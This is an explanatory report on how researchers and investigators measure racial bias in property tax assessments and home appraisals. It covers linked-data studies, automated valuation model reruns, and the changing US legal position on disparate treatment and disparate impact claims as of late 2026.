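The model that Smith and colleagues tested gives neighbours with the same existing assessment and sale date the same new value. Its effect on the owner gap depends on why neighbours' ratios differ, and on how strongly the new values follow the old ones:

new owner gap = e × (gap in old assessments) − (gap in sale prices)

Each gap is the percentage difference in value between Black owners' homes and their white neighbours' homes, and e is the percentage by which a home's new value rises when its old assessment is 1 per cent higher. The table shows the new gap, in percentage points, for two block groups where the old gap was 6 points.

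| Source of the old gap | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black owners' homes have equal assessments but sell for 6% less | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Black owners' homes sell for the same but have assessments 6% higher | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If the gap comes from house defects that the assessor can't see, the census data can't reduce it. If it comes from past appeals, a model that relies less on old assessments would shrink it but would also discard its only information about the individual house. Owners could then appeal the new values, and unequal appeals could widen the gap again.

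If the reform eliminated disparities between neighbourhoods but didn't change those within them, the national gap for Black owners would fall from about 13 per cent to about 6 per cent. An audit that compared only block groups would find no disparity, even though that 6 per cent gap remained.

The 2020 draft simulated a different reform that ties the growth of each assessment to a price index for its ZIP code. Avenancio-León and Howard estimated that this would cut racial inequality by 55 to 70 per cent, a little more than the share of the gap that lies between neighbourhoods. The index may therefore have also narrowed the gap between neighbours, perhaps because unequal appeals cannot affect growth set by an index.

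### Purchase appraisals

In *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, Jackson (2024) linked purchase appraisals to buyers' race. The appraisals were submitted to the mortgage company Fannie Mae between mid-2018 and the end of 2020. Jackson, a researcher at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, could match them to HMDA data by the property's location, which the public version omits. Jackson counted an appraisal as low if it was below the contract price minus any money the seller had agreed to give back to the buyer.

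About 8 per cent of white buyers received a low appraisal, compared with 12 per cent of Black buyers and 13 per cent of Hispanic buyers. Jackson then adjusted for 61 property features and compared buyers within smaller areas. The adjusted figures are percentage-point differences from white buyers.

| Buyers compared | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | Asian buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the country | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
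| Same metropolitan area | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Same county | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Same tract | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Within the same tract, Black, Hispanic and Asian buyers were on average slightly less likely than white buyers to get a low appraisal. Across a whole county or metropolitan area, they were more likely to get one because they more often bought in tracts where low appraisals were common. An auditor with only tract averages would see more low appraisals in minority areas and could easily conclude, contrary to the pattern within tracts, that appraisers undervalue homes when the buyer is Black.

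Jackson also estimated the differences separately by the minority share of a tract's population. In tracts where minorities were at most half the population, Black buyers were 0.2 points less likely than white buyers to get a low appraisal, and Hispanic buyers were 0.6 points less likely. In majority-minority tracts, Black buyers were about 0.9 points more likely than white buyers to get one, and Hispanic buyers were about 0.5 points more likely.

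The paper's introduction badly overstates the result when it describes minority buyers in majority-minority tracts as "nearly twice as likely" as white buyers to get a low appraisal. About 12.7 per cent of all appraisals in those tracts were low, so the extra 0.9 percentage points for minority buyers makes a low appraisal only about 7 per cent more likely. What nearly doubles is the extra risk compared with a white buyer in a majority-white tract, which rises from 1.3 points for a white buyer in a majority-minority tract to 2.1 points for a Black buyer there.

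These estimates for the two kinds of tract also come from a regression with fixed effects for metropolitan areas, not tracts. It compares a Black buyer in one majority-minority tract with white buyers in any such tract in the same metropolitan area. Tracts that are 55 per cent minority and 95 per cent minority both count as majority-minority, but low appraisals were more common in tracts with the higher share. Jackson adjusted for tract features such as median income and age, but some of the 0.9 points may still reflect which tracts Black buyers bought in. Running the same regression with tract fixed effects would show how much.

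A low appraisal also raised the chance that the lender refused the loan by 3.9 percentage points for white buyers, 4.7 for Hispanic buyers and 5.6 for Black buyers, after adjusting for credit score, debts and other factors. An audit that counted only low appraisals would miss this difference. Jackson couldn't tell whether Black buyers had less spare cash to cover the shortfall, had less success renegotiating the price, or met stricter lenders.

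HMDA data give the race of the buyer, so none of this evidence describes Black homeowners who are selling. The appraiser is more likely to meet the seller, and the house still contains the seller's belongings. If appraisers react to the seller, a study of buyers' race could easily miss the effect.

### Refinance appraisals

A borrower who refinances already owns the home and usually lives in it, so the loan file gives the race of the person the appraiser is likely to meet. But a refinance has no sale price to check the appraisal against, so researchers use a value from an automated valuation model (AVM) instead.

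In *Appraising the Appraisal*, Williamson and Palim (2022) of Fannie Mae linked 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 to records of the homes' owners. They compared each appraisal with values from two of the company's own models.

| Owner and tract | Appraisals | Median difference from first AVM | Median difference from second AVM | At least 10% too high | At least 10% too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
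| Black, majority-white | 55,479 | −0.58% | −0.39% | 10% | 12% |
| White, majority-white | 1,653,792 | +0.42% | +0.65% | 16% | 12% |
| Black, majority-Black | 34,193 | −0.25% | −0.63% | 13% | 14% |
| White, majority-Black | 20,548 | +1.84% | +0.63% | 23% | 12% |

The counts show that neighbourhood data can be a poor guide to an owner's race. About 62 per cent of the Black owners' appraisals were in majority-white tracts, and white owners accounted for 38 per cent of the appraisals in majority-Black tracts.

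Relative to both models' estimates, Black owners' appraisals were slightly lower than white owners' in both kinds of tract. The difference was clearest among high appraisals. In majority-Black tracts, 23 per cent of white owners' appraisals were at least 10 per cent above the AVM, compared with 13 per cent of Black owners'. Very low appraisals were about equally common for both groups.

These are simple medians and percentages, not adjusted for the house or its location within the tract. White owners in mostly Black tracts may have bought renovated homes in the parts that were gentrifying, where an AVM's estimates could easily lag behind market prices. Williamson and Palim raise gentrification themselves and call their results "indicative of possible bias but not conclusive". The difference between white and Black owners' medians in majority-Black tracts also depends on the model, at 2.1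 points with the first AVM and 1.3 with the second. Fannie Mae built both models using its database of past appraisals, so they may reproduce any bias that appraisers share.

Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, studied an earlier period and a riskier part of the market. They used over 220,000 refinance loans made between 2000 and 2007 by New Century, a subprime lender that went bankrupt. The lender's files gave the owner's race and the appraiser's name. To add AVM values, they matched 40 per cent of the loans to another data set by ZIP code, first payment date, credit score, loan amount and type of interest rate.

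They compared owners in the same ZIP code who had used the same appraiser, after adjusting for year and property type. Relative to the AVM, appraisals were 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners. They calculated that 0.9 points is about $2,300 on a home appraised at $278,000. An average ZIP code has seven or eight times the population of a block group, so this comparison controls for location less closely than the assessment study does.

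The researchers also asked whether the AVM itself undervalued Black owners' homes. For purchase loans, the AVM's value was about 2 per cent further below the sale price when the buyer was Black. They used this relationship to predict what the refinanced homes would have sold for, and compared the appraisals with those predictions instead of the AVM's values. The shortfall grew to 3.6 points for Black owners and 2.0 points for Hispanic owners.

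Most of the larger estimate therefore depends on the correction, which treats the sale price as the home's true value. Avenancio-León and Howard cite research showing that Black and Hispanic buyers pay about 2 per cent more than white buyers for the same home. If so, the correction could count overpayment as extra value, setting the benchmark too high for Black owners and making their appraisals look too low. The 0.9-point estimate could be too low, since it would leave out any undervaluation that appraisers and the AVM share. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if the AVM doesn't account for differences in the homes' condition.

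The paper's conclusion changed between drafts. An early abstract, quoted in Public Citizen's *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*, reported no "large, systematic differences" in the ratio of appraisals to AVM values. A later summary, Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues' *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, gives discounts of 1.8 to 4.2 points and describes the results as evidence of systemic bias. In that summary, the discount for Black owners was 4.2 points with white appraisers and 4.1 points with Black appraisers, which doesn't fit a simple account of white appraisers marking down Black owners' homes.

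Although their estimates differ, both refinance studies found small average differences against Black owners, and neither found that Black owners were much more likely to get an extremely low appraisal. One reason the estimates differ is that one study covers subprime loans made before the financial crisis, while the other covers Fannie Mae borrowers under stricter rules. Another is that only Ambrose and colleagues adjusted for the appraiser and corrected the AVM.

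More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Guo (2025) stresses that unobserved differences in housing quality matter when comparing valuations by race. In *Appraisal and Gender*, Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2026) used loans from 2000 to 2007 to compare male and female appraisers, including how they valued homes of owners of different races, and mostly found no differences.

### Owners missing from the linked data

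HMDA data cover loans, so they omit people who bought with cash or inherited a home. They may also omit owners who paid off a mortgage years ago and never refinanced. To be included in the assessment study, an owner had to have a matched loan and then sell the home, both within the period the records covered. A widow who has lived in the same house since 1975 would not appear, although someone in her position may be the least likely to notice an assessment error or appeal it.

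Matching can also fail more often for some homes than for others. Avenancio-León and Howard found that matched homes sold for about 4 per cent more than unmatched ones in the same jurisdiction and were in tracts where the Black share was 0.7 percentage points lower. These differences are small compared with the gaps they measured. But the racial comparison uses tract figures, because the owners' race is missing for the homes that failed to match, so it can't show whether the matched Black owners in a tract resemble the unmatched ones.

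Some matches will also be wrong. If a lender made two loans of $212,000 in one tract in the same year, a home can be matched to the wrong borrower and assigned that person's race. Since both borrowers live in the same tract, these errors barely affect the differences between tracts, but they shrink the measured gap between neighbours. If one match in ten assigned a home the race of a random borrower nearby, a true owner gap of 6.6 per cent would appear as 5.9 per cent.

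Studies also differ in how they classify couples. When one borrower was Black and the other was white, Avenancio-León and Howard used the race of the first applicant, Jackson left the race blank, and Williamson and Palim counted the household as Black.

The data are even weaker for claims about low-income owners, because HMDA records give income only at the time of application. Someone who earned $70,000 when they borrowed in 2006 and retired on $28,000 in 2014 is still recorded as earning $70,000 when they sell in 2015. Avenancio-León and Howard found a racial gap between neighbours at every level of reported income, which is good evidence that income at application doesn't explain the gap. But it doesn't show how homes were assessed if their owners were poor when the tax bill arrived.

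### Other records of owners' race and income

Some questions don't require matching, because the public HMDA files list each applicant's race and often the lender's reason for refusing a loan. Reinvestment Fund's *Examining Evidence of Racial Equality in Home Appraising* used these files to count refinance applications in Philadelphia that lenders refused because of the collateral, which usually means the home's value. It used refusals partly because the government withholds so many of its tract-level appraisal statistics to protect privacy.

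However, a refusal over collateral is a rough indicator of a low appraisal. In Jackson's purchase data, only about 40 per cent of such refusals involved a low appraisal. Lenders also reject homes as collateral for other reasons, such as an unusual design.

Voter registration files are a better option in the few southern states that record race, including North Carolina, Florida and Georgia. They list names and addresses, so an auditor can match them to the owners in a county's property file, including owners who paid cash. They leave out people who aren't registered, and landlords who live elsewhere are harder to match. They also contain no income data, so an auditor can't use them to support claims about poor owners.

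The Census Bureau has the fullest records. It holds people's answers about race and tax data on their incomes, and approved researchers can link the two in secure facilities. If they added a county's property file, they could compare Black and white owners, or poor and rich ones, on the same street in the same year, including owners without mortgages. Approval is slow, and the Bureau checks results before release to protect privacy, so this approach suits a national study better than a county's annual audit.

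A county without access to such records can instead survey owners in mixed block groups about their race. Matching the answers to its appeal records would show whether neighbours of different races appeal at different rates, even among owners who have never sold.

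## Testing a claim about one homeowner

Linked records can show that Black owners have higher assessments than their white neighbours on average. That average difference is weak evidence for an owner who wants her own assessment reduced, or who thinks an appraiser undervalued her home because she is Black.

### A small gap among large errors

Avenancio-León and Howard found a gap of about 5 per cent in assessment ratios between Black and white neighbours in Cook County. Errors on individual homes are much larger. Liu found that assessments in Chicago missed the sale price by 28 per cent on average, even after the reform.

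If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, an average miss of 28 per cent means a standard deviation of about 35 per cent. For a Black owner and a white neighbour picked at random, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 35 × √2, or about 50 points. The 5-point gap shifts the average difference by only a tenth of that. The Black owner's assessment is therefore higher relative to price than the neighbour's about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

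The 54 per cent is only an illustration, because the gap and the error spread come from different samples. The gap is for owners with matched mortgage records who sold between 2005 and 2016, while the spread is for Chicago sales after 2021. Neighbours also share some of their error, and the shared part cancels out when they are compared. If the remaining standard deviation were 25 per cent, the Black owner would have the higher error 56 per cent of the time. With the original spread, the gap would have to be about 82 points for that share to reach 95 per cent.

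If white owners' errors average zero, then with the same spread the county would over-assess about 39 in 100 white owners and about 44 in 100 Black owners by more than 10 per cent. Lowering every Black owner's assessment by 5 points would reduce the 44 to 39, so most of those Black owners would still be over-assessed by that much.

Even that assumes the gap is the same for everyone. A 5 per cent average gap could also arise if one Black owner in ten had an assessment 50 per cent too high because of race and the other nine were unaffected. A county with no average gap could still have an employee who raised one owner's assessment out of prejudice.

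Someone investigating a single case has to find out whether the value was wrong, whether the method used race or a stand-in for it, and whether a person reacted to the owner's race. The answers can differ, because a prejudiced appraiser may arrive at the right value by luck, and a typing error in the floor area may produce a very wrong one.

### Was the value wrong?

The best single piece of evidence is usually a recent sale of the home itself between unconnected parties. Suppose a county values a house at $345,000 as of January 2026, and the owner bought it for $300,000 a year earlier. If local prices rose 5 per cent in that year, the house was worth about $315,000, and its assessment ratio ($345,000 divided by $315,000) is about 1.10. Whether the owner is overtaxed depends on the county's typical ratio. If that is 0.95, she pays about 15 per cent too much, but if it is also 1.10, she pays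 her normal share.

An owner's home could be badly misvalued because of what the market does after the valuation date. In Cook County's southern suburbs, Liu found that the price boom stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. The county reassessed the area that year, and its new values in those neighbourhoods were higher than the prices homes then sold for. In Chicago, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same algorithm left homes there under-assessed.

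Even a fresh sale price may include a racial discount, which this comparison would miss.

Without a recent sale, the investigator can use comparable homes, as appraisers do. Grodzicki and colleagues describe the usual method: the appraiser gathers details of the home, picks the most similar properties, and adjusts for each feature that differs. Here is an invented example for a house that an appraiser valued at $265,000:

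| Comparable home | Sale price | How it differs from the owner's home | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $320,000 | Extra bathroom | −$12,000 | $308,000 |
| Second | $290,000 | No garage | +$15,000 | $305,000 |
| Third | $335,000 | Renovated kitchen | −$20,000 | $315,000 |

These sales suggest a value of about $309,000, so the next step is to check which sales the appraiser used. If those sales were older, or were of homes further away or in worse condition, the $265,000 appraisal looks like an error. If the appraiser passed over three sales on the same street and used three from a poorer, mostly Black area a mile away, that choice is also evidence about the appraiser's method.

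Independent appraisals help most when two or three appraisers value the home without knowing the disputed figure. Competent appraisers can disagree by several per cent, so one appraisal that comes out slightly higher is weak evidence that the disputed figure is too low.

A home buyer who thinks an appraisal is wrong can ask the lender for a reconsideration of value. Grodzicki and colleagues explain that the buyer submits a written request with evidence that the appraiser missed relevant information or compared the home with the wrong sales. The lender then decides whether to order a second appraisal. The request and the reply leave a record of the reasons each side gave at the time.

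### Did the valuation use race or a stand-in for it?

The investigator starts with the list of inputs to the automated valuation model (AVM). Race is unlikely to be on it, but other inputs may correlate closely with race, such as the block-group figures on income and food assistance that Smith and colleagues used. Such inputs may also predict prices well for ordinary reasons, so finding one on the list does little to confirm or refute the claim. The investigator needs to know how much it changed the model's estimate for this home.

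That takes a rerun of the model. The first run should use the version and inputs that were in force on the valuation date, with nothing changed. If it doesn't reproduce the model's recorded output, the investigator has the wrong version or the wrong data. If it does, but the owner's notice shows a different value, someone changed the value after the model ran, and the manual adjustments become the main evidence. Only then is it worth changing one input at a time. The results for an invented house in a mostly Black block group might look like this:

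| Run | Model's value |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs as recorded, including a floor area of 1,900 square feet | $310,000 |
| Floor area corrected to 1,400 square feet | $262,000 |
| Floor area corrected, and median income taken from a mostly white block group | $281,000 |
| Floor area corrected, and all location inputs taken from that block group | $325,000 |

The second run reveals an ordinary mistake that had added $48,000. The last two runs show how much the model relies on income and on location as a whole.

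If this house had a white owner, it would still have the same location, schools, traffic noise and nearby sales. None of the model's inputs would change, so its estimate would still be $262,000, not the higher value from the last run. The $63,000 difference is the model's estimate of how much more buyers pay for the other location. It may include a discount that buyers apply to Black neighbourhoods, but the rerun can't separate that discount from the rest of the difference.

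Changing only one input can also miss the effect of a proxy. Suppose low-income areas nearly always have many households on food assistance. The model can learn the same pattern from either figure, and if it mostly uses food assistance, changing income will barely change the value. The altered inputs may also describe a rich area with many households on food assistance. Such areas hardly exist, so the model has few sales to learn from. Liu cites research by Ascarza and Israeli on a similar problem in marketing, where removing protected traits from a model did not remove the disparity because other inputs carried the same information.

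A more thorough test is to retrain the model without any of the suspect inputs, then compare its accuracy and home values with the original model's across all homes. If the retrained model predicts prices equally well and stops overvaluing homes in Black areas, the developer will have a hard time defending the original inputs. But this comparison tests the system as a whole, so the owner still has to check how her own home's value changed.

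Outsiders can attempt some of this in Cook County because the assessor publishes the code and documentation, but nobody can rerun the county's old, undocumented adjustments. AVM vendors generally keep their code and documentation private, so an investigator may need help from a regulator or a court.

No one can rerun a human appraiser's judgment, but statistics can suggest where to look. Grodzicki and colleagues used federal appraisal records from 2015 to 2019 to study how often appraisers valued a home below its agreed price. Low appraisals were 66 per cent more common in tracts where half the residents were Black than in tracts with no Black residents. Differences in the properties, comparable sales, neighbourhoods, local markets and appraisers accounted for 64 per cent of that gap.

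To separate the effect of racial make-up from that of recent neighbourhood changes, the study also used each tract's Black share in 1970 to predict its share today. On that estimate, raising the Black share by 50 points raises the chance of a low appraisal by 1.1 percentage points, or about 13 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 8.3 to 9.4 per cent. If the estimate is right and the effect only adds low appraisals, racial make-up caused about one in nine low appraisals in a half-Black tract. A buyer with a low appraisal there can't tell from this whether racial make-up caused hers.

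Another of their results is more useful in a single case. The effect mostly disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighbourhood before, or when many other appraisals had taken place there in the previous quarter. The researchers interpret this as evidence that appraisers rely on racial make-up more because they lack better information than because of dislike. An investigator should therefore find out whether the appraiser knew the area. Ignorance isn't a defence, though, because an appraiser who relies on racial make-up for lack of better information is still using race.

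Goldstein and Squires go further, arguing from national appraisal statistics that without racial or ethnic bias there would be no reason for low appraisals to be more common in minority areas. The 64 per cent explained by other factors is a good reason to doubt this, although some of those factors, such as which appraisers work where, could themselves involve race.

### Did a person react to the owner's race?

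An appraiser can react only to what they know or guess about the owner. When a home is for sale, the estate agent often advises the seller to be out during the visit, and a vacant house may hold no clue to who owned it. In a refinance, the appraiser usually meets the owner or at least sees family photographs. So the investigator first needs to find out who was at home, what was on the walls and which names were on the appraisal order.

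The most direct test is to repeat the appraisal with the owner's identity concealed. Paul and Tenisha Tate-Austin, a Black couple in Marin City, California, did this in 2020. They said an appraiser had valued their home at $995,000 for a refinance. Before a second appraisal, they took down their family photographs, and a white friend put up her own and posed as the owner. The second appraiser valued the home at $1,482,500, about 49 per cent more. The couple sued in federal court in 2021 and settled with the first appraiser in 2023, so no court decided whether race had caused the difference.

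A gap that large is hard to explain as ordinary disagreement, so at least one of the two values was probably badly wrong. The gap is weaker evidence of the cause, because the second visit involved a different apparent owner but also a different appraiser, a later date and a new choice of comparable sales. Checking both reports against nearby sales would show which value was further off and where the two appraisers differed.

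A second appraisal can also come in higher than the first without any prejudice, because owners tend to seek one when the first seems low. Suppose a group of houses are all worth $500,000, and unbiased appraisals vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $40,000. If owners ask for a second appraisal only when the first is below $450,000, about one in ten will do so. Their first appraisals will average about $431,000 and their second $500,000. This 16 per cent rise would appear even if the same owner met both appraisers.

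A fair test would assign identities at random. With the same spread of 8 per cent, measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 20 appraisals with the Black owner present and 20 with a white stand-in. Few owners could pay for that. A researcher could instead order one appraisal of each kind for 100 homes, tossing a coin to decide which came first, and measure the average difference to within about 2 points. But this would again measure a gap between groups and would not show how one appraiser treated one owner.

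Documents are often more informative about one owner's claim than another appraisal. An investigator can look for remarks about the neighbourhood, emails between the lender and the appraiser, a stated reason that changes when challenged, and the same appraiser's reports on similar homes with white owners. Assessors' staff seldom meet owners, but they see names on appeals, so an investigator can also compare how they handled similar appeals on the same street.

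These cases can last for years without a finding either way. *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case* (Martinez, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department and the mortgage lender Rocket were willing to settle a Biden-era complaint involving a Black homeowner.

### Individual and statistical proof in US law

To prove disparate treatment, the owner has to persuade a court that, more likely than not, someone intentionally treated her worse because of her race. She may have direct evidence, such as a racist email, but courts also accept circumstantial evidence. Typically, she shows that similar homes with white owners got better treatment, the appraiser or lender gives another reason for the difference, and she tries to prove that this reason is a pretext.

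Statistics can support such a case but are rarely enough to win it. The 54 per cent figure is the chance that a Black owner's error is higher than a neighbour's. The chance that race caused her error could be far lower, so the figure doesn't show that her claim meets a "more likely than not" standard.

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent, and statistics are central to it. Under the framework that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted in 2013, the plaintiff must show that a particular policy causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant can answer that the policy serves a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve it too. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but held that a statistical disparity isn't enough without a policy that caused it. An auditor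 who retrains a model without its suspect inputs gathers evidence on whether those inputs cause the disparity and whether a less discriminatory model would serve the same need.

### The federal position in late 2026

Disparate treatment remains illegal under all the main federal statutes. Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate impact since 2025, and its status now varies by statute.

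The Fair Housing Act covers appraisals and home loans. The January plan to remove HUD's disparate-impact regulations under the Act was still only a proposal when HUD (2026) reopened part of the consultation in August, although Goldstein and Squires wrote in October as if the regulations had already been removed. Owners could still bring disparate-impact claims without the regulations because the claims rest on court precedent, as Kelly (2026) explains in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*. But they may get less help from the government. *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (National Apartment Association, 2026) reports that HUD has said it will give priority to claims of intentional discrimination. HUD also disbanded its task force on appraisal bias in 2025.

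The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. In a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that the Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as a first in nearly 50 years. Two civil rights and community groups sued to overturn the rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The courts may not accept the Bureau's reading.

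Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, which can include county governments. A 2001 Supreme Court decision limits private lawsuits under Title VI to claims of intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HUD proposed the same change in August. Owners who dispute an assessment usually have to start locally in any case, because a federal statute generally stops federal courts from blocking a state or local tax when state courts offer an adequate remedy.

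HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to consider race to avoid unequal results, and that this conflicts with the ban on intentional discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar complaint about a new rule in New Jersey, which it sued to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument is somewhat persuasive where a lender would have to set different standards by race, but much less so for home valuation, where correcting floor areas or adding location data doesn't involve the owner's race.

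State law therefore matters more now. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

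The 2024 interagency AVM rule has been in force since October 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), it applies to lenders and to firms that package mortgages for investors, so it doesn't cover a county assessor's model. FHFA lists five standards: compliance with nondiscrimination law, a high level of confidence in the estimates, protection against data manipulation, avoidance of conflicts of interest, and random sample testing.

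The regulators gave no guidance on how to make an AVM comply with fair lending law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024). A firm could have sound policies and test its average errors without ever looking at a particular owner's home. The nondiscrimination standard also relies on existing law, so the dispute over disparate impact leaves unclear how much a lender must test for unequal results.

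### Records to request

An owner can get some of these records by asking, since mortgage lenders must generally give applicants copies of their appraisals and AVM values. Public records laws may help an owner get assessment records. Getting other records may require a regulator or a lawsuit.

- The property record, with floor area, condition, photographs and the date of the last inspection.
- Every value given to the home in that valuation cycle, starting with the model's own output, with the name of whoever changed it and the reason.
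- The model's version, its inputs for the home, the latest sale it learned from, and the sales that most influenced the result.
- The full appraisal report, any earlier appraisals of the home, and evidence of how often the appraiser had worked nearby.
- Messages between the owner, lender, appraiser and any company that arranged the appraisal, including what they knew about the owner.
- Appeals or requests for reconsideration, with the evidence submitted and the reply.
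- The same records for similar homes nearby, including some with owners of another race.
- For a lender's AVM, the policies and test results that the firm keeps under the 2024 rule.
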